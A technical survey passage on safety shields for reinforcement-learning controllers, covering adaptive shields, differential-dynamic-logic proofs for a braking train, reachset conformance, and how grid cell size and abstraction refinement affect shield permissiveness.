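Two recent methods do compute shields. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) starts from a safety proof that contains unknown parameters and estimates them while the agent runs. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) learns the form of the law from data instead of taking it from an expert.

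Kwon and colleagues simulate robots whose mass, friction, damping, inertia and gravity change from one episode to the next. The robots cannot observe these values. The method predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions:

predicted next state = b₁ · g₁(s, a) + … + bₖ · gₖ(s, a)

A neural network learns the functions g in advance from 1,000 episodes. During a run, the method fits the weights b to the transitions observed so far. The weights serve as the unknown constants, and every observation helps to estimate them, wherever the robot was at the time.

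If the robot is too far from any hazard to reach it in one step, the shield lets the robot act freely. Otherwise, the shield samples several actions from the robot's policy, predicts the result of each and subtracts a safety margin based on recent prediction errors. It picks at random among the safest actions that still pass. If none passes, it uses the one with the best score.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

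δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

where δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds its margin, and ε̄ accounts for steps where the shield finds no safe action. They aimed for δ = 2%. Even if a safe action is always available, this permits 20 unsafe steps in 1,000. The theorem also gives no value for ε̄, and if ε̄ is 1, the bound allows every step to be unsafe. The shield typically looks only one or two steps ahead, so it may let a robot enter a state from which it can no longer avoid an accident. This is a much weaker guarantee than the one from a safety game or a risk budget.

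The tests covered two types of robot and four tasks, including reaching a goal and pushing an object. Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with a training method that discourages risky actions. This combination had fewer violations than the standard algorithm it was built on and earned competitive rewards, even though the comparison algorithms received the true parameter values. It also did well with parameter values outside the training range and with more obstacles. The full safety check was needed in 7% to 29% of steps, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer to run.

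All these results come from simulations with three training runs per method. Kwon and colleagues warn that the shield may fail if the data used to learn the functions g cover extreme conditions poorly. The fitting procedure always returns some weights, even when no combination of the functions describes the real dynamics. The safety margin grows only after the predictions start to go wrong, so a robot that suddenly reaches ice takes its first steps with a margin calculated for dry ground.

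## Shields from physical laws and bounds

Kwon and colleagues use a neural network to learn how their robots move. Many machines don't need this step because their equations are already known from physics, except for a few constants such as brake grip or track slope. An expert who can bound each constant can then prove which actions are safe. The proof works with formulas, so it covers every position and speed without a list of states or a grid.

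### A train that must stop in time

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, by Feng, Zhu, Platzer and Laurent, begins with a standard example from railway control. A train at position x with speed v must not pass point e, the end of the track that the network has cleared for it. At each decision the train either brakes at rate B or accelerates at rate A, and the next decision follows within T seconds.

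A train that brakes at a constant rate B travels v²/(2B) before it stops. It can therefore stop in time if

x + v²/(2B) ≤ e

The states that satisfy this inequality play the same role as the winning region of a safety game. Braking never takes the train out of them, because the train moves forward by exactly as much as its stopping distance shrinks. Accelerating can. After T seconds of acceleration the train has reached x + vT + AT²/2, and its speed has risen to v + AT. To be able to stop from there, it needs

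x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The shield allows acceleration only under this condition. Checking it at the end of the period is enough, because its left side only grows while the train accelerates.

Feng and colleagues make the argument rigorous in differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems in which a program makes separate decisions while the physical world changes continuously. The statement to prove has the form

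Init → [(Ctrl ; Plant)*] Safe

Ctrl is the choice between braking and, if the condition holds, accelerating. Plant lets the train move according to the equations x′ = v and v′ = a for up to T seconds. The star repeats the two any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula means that a train that starts in a state from which it can stop in time (Init) never passes e (Safe). The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, rules out a violation and stays true after each round of decision and motion. Here the invariant is the first inequality. A person has to find the invariant, and the program KeYmaera X then checks the proof.

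The proof keeps A, B, T and e as symbols, so it holds for every train. It also holds for journeys of any length. During the journey, the shield only has to check the acceleration condition using the current values. If the agent chooses to accelerate and the condition fails, the shield brakes instead.

### What uncertain brakes cost

Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s, can accelerate at 1 m/s², and has a controller that chooses an action once per second. Accelerating for one second moves the train 20.5 m forward and raises its speed to 21 m/s. It then needs 441/(2B) metres to stop, where B is the braking rate that the expert can guarantee. The distance to e at which the shield still allows acceleration therefore depends on B.

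| Guaranteed braking | Stopping distance at 20 m/s | Distance needed before accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 400 m | 461.5 m |
| 0.8 m/s² | 250 m | 296.1 m |
| 1.0 m/s² | 200 m | 241 m |

If the brakes always deliver 1.0 m/s² but the expert can guarantee only 0.5, the shield forbids acceleration 220.5 m earlier than necessary. Raising the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.8 recovers about 165 m of this distance, and raising it from 0.8 to 1.0 recovers another 55 m. As the guarantee falls toward zero, the required distance grows without limit. If the worst case is a slope that cancels the brakes completely, no distance is long enough, and the shield becomes useless, as the water tank's shield did when the outflow could exceed the inflow. Overestimating the braking rate is more dangerous than underestimating it, because the shield may then let the train accelerate when it can no longer stop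 in time.

### Bounds that tighten during the run

With fixed constants, the shield stays as strict on the last day as on the first. Feng and colleagues therefore put adjustable bounds into the proof in place of the constants. In their second version of the train, the agent commands an acceleration u, but the train's actual acceleration is

θu + φ

The factor θ describes how strongly the train responds to commands, and φ is a constant push, for example from a tailwind. Neither is known. The shield stores a lower and an upper bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. For a full brake command of strength B, the braking rate it can rely on is

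θ_low · B − φ_high

Suppose B is 1 m/s² and the expert initially knows only that θ is at least 0.8 and φ at most 0.3. The guaranteed rate is then 0.5 m/s². If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.1, the rate rises to 0.8 m/s². As long as the train's real acceleration stays within 1 m/s², the distance it needs before accelerating falls from 461.5 m to 296.1 m. Nobody has to repeat the proof, because it holds for any true bounds.

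The measurements come from ordinary driving. The shield estimates θ from two readings of the actual acceleration under different commands, dividing the difference between the readings by the difference between the commands. Once it has an upper bound on θ, it can derive an upper bound on φ from each reading taken while coasting or braking.

The designer must also prove that tightening the bounds never shrinks the region that the invariant describes. Otherwise, new information about a train's brakes could mean that its current state no longer counts as safe, with no proven action left. The train's invariant meets this requirement because tightening either bound can only raise the guaranteed braking rate. The designer must also show that the invariant always permits at least one action, which for the train is full braking.

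### Paying for each update

Sensors are noisy, so no reading gives a bound that is certainly true. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average of n readings plus a margin of

σ · z / √n

is an upper bound on the true value, except with a small probability ε. The number z depends on ε and is about 5.2 for ε = 10⁻⁷. With σ = 0.1 m/s², a single reading needs a margin of 0.52 m/s², which is too wide to help much with the train's brakes. Averaging 25 readings reduces it to 0.10.

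The designer fixes a total error budget at the start. Each update subtracts its ε from the budget, and the shield skips any update whose ε exceeds what remains. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps its current bounds. It remains safe but stops becoming less restrictive.

A separate inference policy decides when to update, which readings to average and how much of the budget to spend. It can be a fixed rule or something the agent learns. Two restrictions prevent it from biasing the result:

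- It may know where and when the sensor took a reading, but not the value. An agent that could see the values might take a hundred readings and keep only the most favourable.
- A reading may be used at only one decision step. After an update, the agent's next move can depend on what the readings showed, so a later choice to use them again would no longer be independent of their values.

### An unknown slope

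In the third version of the train, the track's slope varies, so a single constant φ cannot describe it. The slope instead adds an unknown acceleration f(x) at position x. The expert specifies that f never exceeds F, which is smaller than the braking rate B, and that f changes by at most k per metre.

With F alone, the shield has to assume that the brakes achieve only B − F. A measurement of the slope at the train's position would justify a higher braking rate, but the shield needs the slope along the whole stopping distance, which depends on the slope. Feng and colleagues resolve this by calculating the stopping distance twice. The pessimistic rate B − F first gives a distance within which the train can certainly stop. Over that distance, the slope's effect can rise from its measured value by at most k times the distance. The shield then recalculates the stopping distance with this smaller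 worst case.

One of the case studies uses B = 4 m/s², F = 3 m/s², k = 0.0025 per second squared and an initial speed of 30 m/s. The pessimistic stopping distance is 450 m, over which f can rise by at most 1.125 m/s². If f is known to be at most zero now, the brakes will achieve at least 2.875 m/s², and the train can stop within 157 m.

This local bound goes out of date as the train moves, so the shield raises it by kv every second, or 0.075 m/s² per second at this speed, until a new measurement provides a better one. For the same reason, a reading taken 100 m away adds 0.25 m/s² to the bound. The inference policy has to balance this increase against the benefit of averaging more readings. It should use a few recent readings on an irregular track with a precise sensor, and many on a smooth track with a noisy sensor.

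### What the theorem guarantees

Feng and colleagues prove that if a run starts in a state that satisfies the invariant, with true initial bounds and a budget of ε, the probability of ever breaking the safety rule is at most ε. This holds however the agent behaves and however long it runs. The physical argument holds as long as the bounds are true, so a violation requires at least one false bound. Each update has some probability of producing a false bound, and these probabilities add up to at most ε.

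Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also use a budget, but theirs limits how much danger the agent may accept through its actions. The train's budget covers only the risk of learning something false, so an agent that learns nothing takes no risk.

The theorem requires that the equations allow every motion the real system can make and that the sensor noise has the assumed distribution. If the agent trains over many episodes in different environments, each with its own risk budget, the risks add up. For 10,000 episodes with a budget of 10⁻⁷ each, the total risk is at most 0.1%.

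### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated case studies. In the first, a train travels over the same hill again and again and keeps what it learns. In the second, every episode has a different track. In the third, a robot must cross a river at night over a bridge at an unknown position, which its lamp reveals only from within 5 metres. In the fourth, an aircraft must avoid an intruder that may or may not follow the rules of a collision avoidance system.

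The table gives averages over three training runs. The return is the total reward per episode after training, and the crash figures are for agents without a shield.

| Case study | Return, no shield | Return, shield with updates | Return, shield without updates | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes after training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, same hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
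| Train, irregular tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 | 0 |
| Train, smooth tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| River crossing | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

Agents with a shield never crashed, with or without updates. When the shield was not updated, they lost much of their reward, even though they still received the learned bounds as an input. The effect was most extreme in the river environment, where the return was −5.0, the penalty for walking around for all 50 steps of an episode without crossing. Without updates, the shield had no information about where the bridge was, so it always kept the robot off it. With updates, the robot learned to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

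In the aircraft example, the budget is 10⁻⁷ per episode and the evidence is yes-or-no. A radio call and an analysis of the intruder's flight path can each indicate that the intruder follows the rules, and each does so wrongly with probability 10⁻⁴. Either alone is too unreliable for the budget, but the two are independent, so both are wrong with probability 10⁻⁸, which is within it. If both indicate this, the agent can rule out some of the intruder's possible manoeuvres and turn less sharply.

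Learning when to update also worked better overall than updating at fixed intervals. Updating at every step earned 9.6 on the irregular tracks but only 6.4 on the smooth ones, where the sensor was noisy. Updating every 20 steps earned 8.5 and 8.7, respectively. The learned policy earned 9.1 on both.

The choice of statistical formula can matter as much as the data. In the first case study, the noise is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s², and the shield typically averages 20 readings. If an update uses 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the budget, Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance of the noise, gives a margin of about 77 m/s². This is useless because the expert already knows that f is at most 3, and agents whose shields used it did no better than agents whose shields were not updated. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the limits of the noise, gives 0.37. Even this is loose, because a single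 reading is never off by more than 0.3, and a margin of 0.3 would use none of the budget.

Feng and colleagues also varied the budget. On the smooth tracks, a budget of 10% per episode led to an average of 124 crashes during training, a budget of 0.1% led to one crash in three training runs, and budgets of 0.001% or less led to none. Training took at least 4,000 episodes, so the theorem allowed an average of 400 or more crashes at 10%. In most of the other tests, even very large budgets caused no crashes, which suggests that the bounds are usually more conservative than necessary.

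These results confirm that the software works as intended, but as in the satellite tests, the simulators use the same assumptions as the shield. The method also takes skilled work. The four case studies required 32 proofs, of which KeYmaera X completed 27 automatically or with trivial help. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can do each of the other five in under an hour. Running the shield adds at most 15% to the training time.

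### Where the first bounds come from

Updates can tighten the bounds, but someone has to supply F, k and the noise distribution beforehand. Some limits follow from the system's design. For example, if a railway permits no gradient steeper than 1 in 50, the slope can change a train's acceleration by at most about 0.2 m/s². The design doesn't set comparable limits for worn brakes or gusts of wind, so engineers usually estimate those from recorded runs.

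An older approach assumes a limit on the measurement error and looks for constants that explain all the data. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) report in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* that this search often found none on real robot arms. Researchers then had to raise the assumed error by hand, and some discarded measurements that lay far from the rest. Discarding outliers is risky for a shield, because they may come from the rare bad runs that the bound has to cover.

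In reachset conformance, the engineer instead keeps the equations and enlarges the disturbances until the model can reproduce every measurement. For each recorded run, a program uses the run's starting state and commands to compute a reachable set for each moment, which contains every output the model could produce then. The model conforms to the data if every measurement lies in the reachable set for its moment. Among the models that pass this test, Liu and colleagues choose the one with the smallest reachable sets, so that the resulting controller is no more conservative than necessary to account for the data. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) extends the method from linear to nonlinear models and to cases where the engineer knows only part of the equations or none of them.

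A brake test (not from these papers) shows how it works and where it can mislead. The model predicts that a train slows by 1 m/s every second, with a disturbance of at most w in either direction. In the recorded run, the train starts at 20 m/s and slows exactly as predicted for nine seconds. In the tenth second it reaches a wet stretch and slows by only 0.6 m/s, which leaves it at 10.4 m/s instead of 10. The model's reachable speeds after ten seconds range from 10 − 10w to 10 + 10w, so w = 0.04 is enough to include the measurement. This suggests a guaranteed braking rate of 0.96 m/s², although the train braked at only 0.6 m/s² in the last second.

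The value of w is small because the model can spread the missing 0.4 m/s over ten seconds. But a shield recalculates from the current speed at every decision, so it relies on the braking rate in each second separately. The engineer can fix this by cutting the recording into one-second pieces and treating each as a new run. The tenth piece then requires w = 0.4, and the guaranteed rate falls to 0.6. For the train at 20 m/s, the distance needed before accelerating rises from 250 m to 388 m.

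*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) compares reachset conformance with this stricter requirement, which it calls simulation conformance. Simulation conformance requires the model to reproduce every measured step from one state to the next, which is close to what the theorem of Feng and colleagues assumes. In tests with a simulated pendulum, models fitted for reachset conformance contained 99% of new runs in their reachable sets but could not reproduce any of those runs step by step. Models fitted for simulation conformance met both standards but were looser, with reachable sets about 1.7 times as wide in a test with a simulated quadrotor.

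Enlarging the disturbances works only if they enter the equations in the right place. Lützow and colleagues describe a pendulum model that allows errors in the applied force but none in how the angle changes. If the measured angle changes in a way that violates its equation, no force error, however large, can explain it, and the program finds no solution. The engineer then knows that the model lacks something. If the errors had only been larger than the model allowed, the program would have enlarged w and the engineer would not have noticed the mismatch.

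### What recorded runs leave out

True reachset conformance covers every run the system could make, but Lützow and Althoff note that engineers can check it only for the runs they have and cannot prove it in general. If the brake tests had ended after nine seconds, the data would have supported w = 0 and a guaranteed rate of 1 m/s². Transition graphs learned from samples have the same weakness.

Statistics can limit how often a new run will fall outside the model. If the program adjusts d disturbance sizes to fit n independent runs, then on average at most a share of

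d / (n + 1)

of new runs will not conform. For the pendulum, with five sizes and 500 runs, this is 1%. Lützow and colleagues also prove a stronger statement, which for the same numbers gives more than 99.9999% confidence that at least 95% of new runs conform. To raise the 95% to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. The number of runs needed depends on how many sizes the program adjusts, so an engineer with little data should let it adjust only a few.

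They also tried the method on measurements from a large industrial robot arm. With 200 recorded runs, the fitted model reproduced the measured joint angles in about 98% of new runs, slightly above the guaranteed average of 97%. But each run lasted only half a second, so if 2% of runs fall outside the model, the arm departs from it about once every 25 seconds of operation. Not every departure causes an accident, but a shield that relies on the model has no proof of safety during a departure. The 2% rate is also far above the risk of 10⁻⁷ per episode in the case studies of Feng and colleagues, who assumed their initial bounds were true.

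The statistical guarantee also requires new runs to come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. Even a large number of brake tests from a dry summer gives no guarantee for icy rails. If engineers choose their tests deliberately, for example to push the machine to its limits, the guarantee covers that mix of tests and not everyday use.

One response is to keep estimating the disturbances during operation. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) does this for a drone. The method predicts the next disturbance bounds from the drone's recent states, actions and disturbances, and recomputes the safe set with them, rather than assuming one maximum disturbance for the whole flight. In tests on consumer-level hardware, this made training less restrictive. The predicted bounds can adapt to a steady wind, but a sudden gust may exceed them.

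The train's shield, by contrast, uses readings from one place to judge the slope of unmeasured track elsewhere only because the expert has guaranteed that the slope changes by at most k per metre. It always allows for the worst slope consistent with the readings and k. For wind or ice, an expert may know of no such limit, and the shield then has to keep the worst-case bound even if conditions in every recorded run were much milder.

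## How coarse a grid can be before the shield blocks too much

The train's shield works without a grid because someone found a formula for its safe states. For many machines, no such formula is known. The designer can instead divide the continuous state space into finitely many cells and have a program find the safe ones by solving a safety game, as the designers of the water tank did with one-litre cells. Some shielding methods leave this step to the user. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), for example, first converts its continuous test problems into finite models, and its guarantees cover only those models. Whether the resulting shield is useful depends largely on the size of the cells.

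### From points to cells

A grid divides the range of each variable into equal intervals, and a cell is one combination of intervals, such as "height between 4.0 and 4.1 metres, speed between 2.0 and 2.1 metres per second". The program then gives cell C a transition to cell C′ under action a if a can take the system from at least one point in C to a point in C′.

Once the program has solved the safety game for these cells, the shield checks at each step which cell contains the current state and allows only that cell's safe actions. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues prove in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) that such a shield is sound, because the grid model includes every real transition.

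The model contains behaviour that no real state has. If one point in a cell is in danger from the left and another from the right, the model treats the cell as a state in danger from both sides. Larger cells contain more varied points, so they combine more dangers in this way.

### A point on a line

Suppose a point must stay on a line from 0 to 10. At each step it moves by +1 or −1, plus a disturbance of up to 0.5 either way. Moving right adds at most 1.5, so it is safe from any position up to 8.5. Likewise, moving left is safe from 1.5 upwards. Both actions are safe between 1.5 and 8.5, which is 70% of the line, and exactly one is safe everywhere else.

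On a grid, the shield can allow an action in a cell only if the action is safe from every point in that cell. It allows "right" only if the cell's right border is at 8.5 or below, and "left" only if the cell's left border is at 1.5 or above.

| Cell width | Number of cells | Share of the line where the shield allows both actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | No shield |
| 5 | 2 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 4 | 50% |
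| 2 | 5 | 60% |
| 1 | 10 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 70% |

With a single cell, the shield blocks "right" because it is unsafe near 10 and "left" because it is unsafe near 0. This leaves no allowed action, although every actual position has a safe one.

With two cells, the shield allows only "right" in the left half and only "left" in the right half. It allows 59% of all the safe actions, but the agent never has a choice. If the agent starts in the left half, it can never get past 6.5, so it cannot fetch anything from position 8.

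In grids that start at 0, no cell allows both actions until the width falls to 4.25. At that width, the cell from 4.25 to 8.5 just fits into the region where both are safe, and the share of states where the shield allows both jumps from 0% to 42.5%. Below that width, smaller cells do not always help. Halving the width from 2 to 1 gains nothing because the new borders at 1 and 9 lie outside the region where both actions are safe. Reducing it from 4.25 to 3 makes the shield worse, because the cell from 6 to 9 extends past 8.5 and the share drops to 30%. Halving the width can never make the shield worse, since each new cell lies inside an old one and has no transitions that the old one lacked.

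The position of the borders can matter as much as their spacing. Shifting the grid of width 1 by half a unit puts borders at 1.5 and 8.5, and its 11 cells then give the full 70%. Three cells with borders at only those two points would do the same. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that computes shields on grids with a separate cell size and offset for each variable, though a designer who already knew the best borders would have little need for it.

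### Why a coarse grid can block everything

On the line, a shield exists for any cell width up to 8.5, because a single step can always bring the point back towards the middle. Systems that take many steps to reach safety need smaller cells, because each step of the game starts again from the whole cell and the errors accumulate.

A train that brakes at 1 m/s² and makes one decision per second shows how this happens. Suppose the designer gives standstill its own cell and divides all other speeds into cells 2 m/s wide. After one second of braking, a train in the cell from 18 to 20 m/s has slowed to between 17 and 19 m/s. If it is at 18.5 m/s, it is still in the same cell, so in the model its speed could again be 20 m/s. The opponent in the safety game can keep the train in this cell forever as it rolls towards the end of the track, so no distance is long enough to stop in and the shield blocks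 every action.

With cells 1 m/s wide, each second of braking moves the train down one cell, and it stops after 20 steps. The speed cells must therefore be no wider than the speed the train loses between decisions. A controller that decides ten times a second would need cells one tenth as wide.

The width of the position cells has a more gradual effect. At each step, the model rounds the train's position up to the next cell border. For a train travelling at 20 m/s, this increases the modelled stopping distance from 200 metres to 300 with 10-metre cells and to 210 with 1-metre cells.

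*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a point circles a round obstacle at a constant distance and so can never hit it. On a grid of square cells, however, each cell near the obstacle contains some point whose next position lies in a cell that touches the obstacle. The program deletes these cells, then the cells that lead to them, until none are left.

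### Cell size and computing time

Brorholt and colleagues measured these effects in their 2023 paper. Their main example is a bouncing ball that a player must never let come to rest. Every 0.1 seconds the player may hit the ball downwards, which works only if the ball is at least 4 metres high. The ball loses between 3% and 15% of its speed at each bounce. They also studied a car that follows another car, an electronic voltage converter and an oil pump. The computing times in the table vary because the program can test more or fewer points in each cell.

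| System | Number of cells | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following car | 190,000 | 2 min | Starting state counts as unsafe |
| Following car | 1.5 million | 13–36 min | Shield |
| Oil pump | 280,000 | 3 min | Starting state counts as unsafe |
| Oil pump | 1.1 million | 32 min to 5 h 23 min | Shield |
| Voltage converter | 310,000 | 1–4 min | Shield only with the fewest test points |
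| Voltage converter | 1.7 million | 4–18 min | Shield |

The car-following example has the same kind of threshold as the line example. Halving the cell size produced a usable shield where the coarser grid had none, but it also multiplied the number of cells by eight, because the model has three continuous variables.

### What sampling does to the guarantee

To find a cell's transitions, the program has to work out where each of the cell's infinitely many points can go. No algorithm can do this exactly in every case for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden events such as bounces. Two methods approximate the answer, one of which overestimates the set of places the points can reach while the other underestimates it.

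A reachability tool computes a region that is guaranteed to contain every possible next position. This may add transitions that cannot happen, but it never misses a real one, so the shield stays sound. Time steps, like grid cells, can be too coarse. Brorholt and colleagues used JuliaReach, a reachability tool that follows the motion in small time steps, on the bouncing ball with 3.6 million cells. With steps of 0.002 seconds, it ran for more than 24 hours and then classified the starting state as unsafe. With steps of 0.001 seconds, it found a shield after 41 hours.

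Their own method simulates the system from a few evenly spaced points in each cell and records where each run ends. With four points per variable, this took 19 minutes on the same grid. But it may miss a transition that occurs only from points between the sampled ones, so the proof of soundness no longer applies.

In tests on a grid of 900,000 cells, a shield built from two sample points per variable, just the corners of each cell, let the ball come to rest in at least one run. With four points per variable, an agent that chose randomly among the allowed actions broke no rule in a million episodes. Brorholt and colleagues give two reasons why missed transitions rarely matter with enough samples. A moderate number of samples finds nearly all transitions, and a shield that labels whole cells as safe or unsafe is often robust to small errors, since a missed transition often leads to a cell with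 the same label as its neighbours.

The voltage converter result is more troubling. On the coarsest grid, the program found a shield with two test points per variable but none with three or four. The extra points revealed transitions that made the starting state unsafe, so the first shield existed only because the program had missed them. Yet that shield also passed its tests without a violation. The missing transitions may have belonged mostly to combinations that no real state can follow, but the method cannot check this.

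A random agent is also a fairly mild test because it does not target gaps in the shield, whereas a learning agent may repeatedly return to a state near the border of the safe region if the reward there is high. Brorholt and colleagues chose a random agent because a trained one might act safely by itself and hardly test the shield.

Uppaal Coshy automates the sampling method. The earlier version varied random quantities systematically or used their worst values, whereas Uppaal Coshy draws them at random and repeats each simulation, for example 20 times for the voltage converter. This works for almost any model that a user can simulate, but it makes rare outcomes easier to miss. In 10,000 test runs of the bouncing ball, a learned policy with the shield had no violations. These runs limit the risk of a violation to about 0.05% per run with 99% confidence, but they are much weaker evidence than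 a million episodes.

A grid also has to end somewhere, but in the bouncing ball example, the ball's height and speed have no obvious limits. Users of Uppaal Coshy can declare everything outside the grid safe or unsafe. Declaring that region unsafe made the shield forbid hits when the ball was already moving fast. Declaring it safe made the shield more permissive, but the user then needs a separate reason to believe that a ball outside the grid is safe.

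### Changing the coordinates

A designer who cannot use smaller cells can sometimes choose better variables. For the point that circles an obstacle, the natural variables are its distance from the centre and its angle. The obstacle's edge and the point's path then both become straight lines, because each stays at a constant distance from the centre. A coarse grid in these coordinates marks only the obstacle as unsafe.

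Brorholt and colleagues prove that the change of coordinates preserves soundness. To find a cell's transitions, the program maps the cell back into the original coordinates, computes all possible next states there, maps those states into the new coordinates and records every cell that contains one. In the experiments, the program used sampling here too instead of computing every next state, so the resulting shields have only statistical support.

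| System | Cells, original variables | Cells, new variables | Time, original variables | Time, new variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 900 | 400 | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |

For the ball, the new variables are its speed and its mechanical energy,

E = 9.81 · height + speed² / 2

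The ball's energy (for a mass of 1 kg) stays constant in flight, so it does not accumulate the rounding errors that build up in the height. When the program used energy and height instead of energy and speed, it marked every cell as unsafe, because a rising ball and a falling ball can have the same energy and height.

The new method probably saves less time for the ball than the table suggests. The 19 minutes appear to come from the 2023 experiments, where the grid had 3.6 million cells. A grid of 900,000 cells took just over two minutes in those experiments, which would make the new method about 100 times faster rather than nearly 1,000. The cell counts are not exactly comparable either, because Brorholt and colleagues chose grids whose shields looked similar when plotted, and neither shield was more permissive everywhere.

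The pole on the cart has no useful conserved quantity. The shield has to keep the pole nearly upright, and a grid of 20 × 20 cells in angle and rotation speed gave no shield, while 30 × 30 cells did. Brorholt and colleagues therefore ran the computation on the 20 × 20 grid for only three rounds. The result was not a valid shield for longer runs, but it showed roughly where the border between safe and unsafe states lay. From this, they fitted a cubic curve through the middle of the safe region and measured rotation speed relative to the curve. In the new coordinates, 20 × 20 cells were enough to produce a shield.

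The better coordinates also helped the agents. The satellite earned a reward for each destination it visited, and its average return was 1.12 without a shield, 0.79 with the shield from the original grid and 1.50 with the shield from the new one. Even with 176,400 cells, the original grid marked a large area around the central obstacle as unsafe, although the satellite could have flown safely through that area. The shields made less difference for the ball, where the agent needed an average of 39.9 hits without a shield, 37.6 with the original grid and 36.6 with the new one.

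### Splitting only the undecided cells

Most cells in a fine grid are unnecessary. Uppaal Coshy computed a shield for the bouncing ball on 1.43 million cells, then merged neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions into 2,972 regions. The small cells had mattered only near the borders between these regions. Merging saves memory when the shield runs on a small device, but the program still has to analyse the full grid first.

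Abstraction refinement instead starts with a few large cells and splits only those where the analysis is inconclusive. To find those cells, the program needs to distinguish real dangers from ones that appear only because the grid is coarse.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to do this for systems with probabilities. Their method separates two kinds of choice that a coarse model tends to mix up. One is the agent's choice of action. The other is the question of where in the cell the system really is, which the agent does not control. They assign these choices to two different players and solve the game twice. In the first version the position is always the best one for the agent, and in the second it is always the worst one:

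low(C) = min over s in C of min over a of Σ P(s, a, C′) · low(C′)

high(C) = max over s in C of min over a of Σ P(s, a, C′) · high(C′)

Here P(s, a, C′) is the probability of moving from point s into cell C′, and violating cells have the value 1. For every point in the cell, the lowest risk the agent can achieve lies between the two results.

*A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) illustrates why the separation matters with a seven-state example in which the true minimum probability is 15%. The two-player game bounds this probability between 0% and 50%, while a model that gives both choices to a single player bounds it only between 0% and 100%.

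A shield can use the same kind of lower and upper bounds on the risk of each action. As with interval models, more precision can change the decision only if the risk limit lies between the two bounds. In that case, the shield may be blocking an action whose true risk is within the limit, and the program should refine the grid.

On the line, with no risk allowed, this depends on whether an action is dangerous from all points in a cell, from none, or from only some. The example starts with two cells of width 5. In the left cell, moving left is dangerous from only some points, so the program splits the cell at 2.5. The part from 2.5 to 5 now allows both actions and needs no more splitting. The program then splits the other part at 1.25. Moving left is dangerous from every point between 0 and 1.25, so it stays blocked there, and only the cell from 1.25 to 2.5 remains undecided. The program splits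 the right half of the line in the same way.

| Rounds of splitting | Cells | Cells in a uniform grid with the same smallest width | Share with both actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 10 | 32 | 68.75% |

Each round adds only two cells, whereas a uniform grid doubles. The second round gains no permissiveness, but it settles which blocks are genuine.

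In larger systems, a cell's bounds may be far apart only because its action leads to another cell whose risk is uncertain, so the cell with the inconclusive action may not be the one to split. Kattenbelt and colleagues therefore look for cells in which the best case and the worst case rely on different points, and they split those cells to separate the points. They prove that at least one such cell exists as long as the bounds differ anywhere. Cells whose two bounds agree need no further splitting.

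They tested this on finite models of network protocols, stopping when the bounds for the starting state differed by less than 0.01%. A model with 2.1 million states needed only 855 groups of states and took 55 minutes. Another with 1.3 million states needed about 4,100 groups and took nine and a half hours. Their prototype had to build the full model before simplifying it. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes a program that derives the groups directly from the model's description, so it can also handle models that are infinite or too large to build.

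In this game, the agent picks its action after the position is settled, while the grid shields described so far need one action that is safe for the whole cell. Every point between 0 and 10 has some action that keeps the agent on the line, so even a single cell of width 10 counts as safe in the game. A shield that then checked the exact position at each step, instead of looking up the cell, would allow both actions on the full 70%. But such a shield must calculate the possible next states during the run, and the program must prove in advance that every point in each cell has a safe action, even if different points need different ones.

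*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) applies refinement to continuous systems. The method computes upper and lower bounds on a safety margin for each cell, then splits the cells that the bounds cannot classify as safe or unsafe. This produces a safe set, which a shield could enforce by allowing only actions that are certain to keep the system inside it. The paper tests the method on five systems with up to five variables.

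Their method also avoids the gaps left by sampling. It simulates one step from the centre of a cell and uses a known limit L on how fast two states can move apart. If every point in the cell is within r of the centre in each variable, then after one step every point is within L · r of where the centre ends up. One simulation therefore covers the whole cell. The method assumes that the motion is deterministic and that the designer knows L. It would not work for the bouncing ball, because when two balls are released almost together, one may have just bounced while the other is still falling, so their velocities differ greatly.

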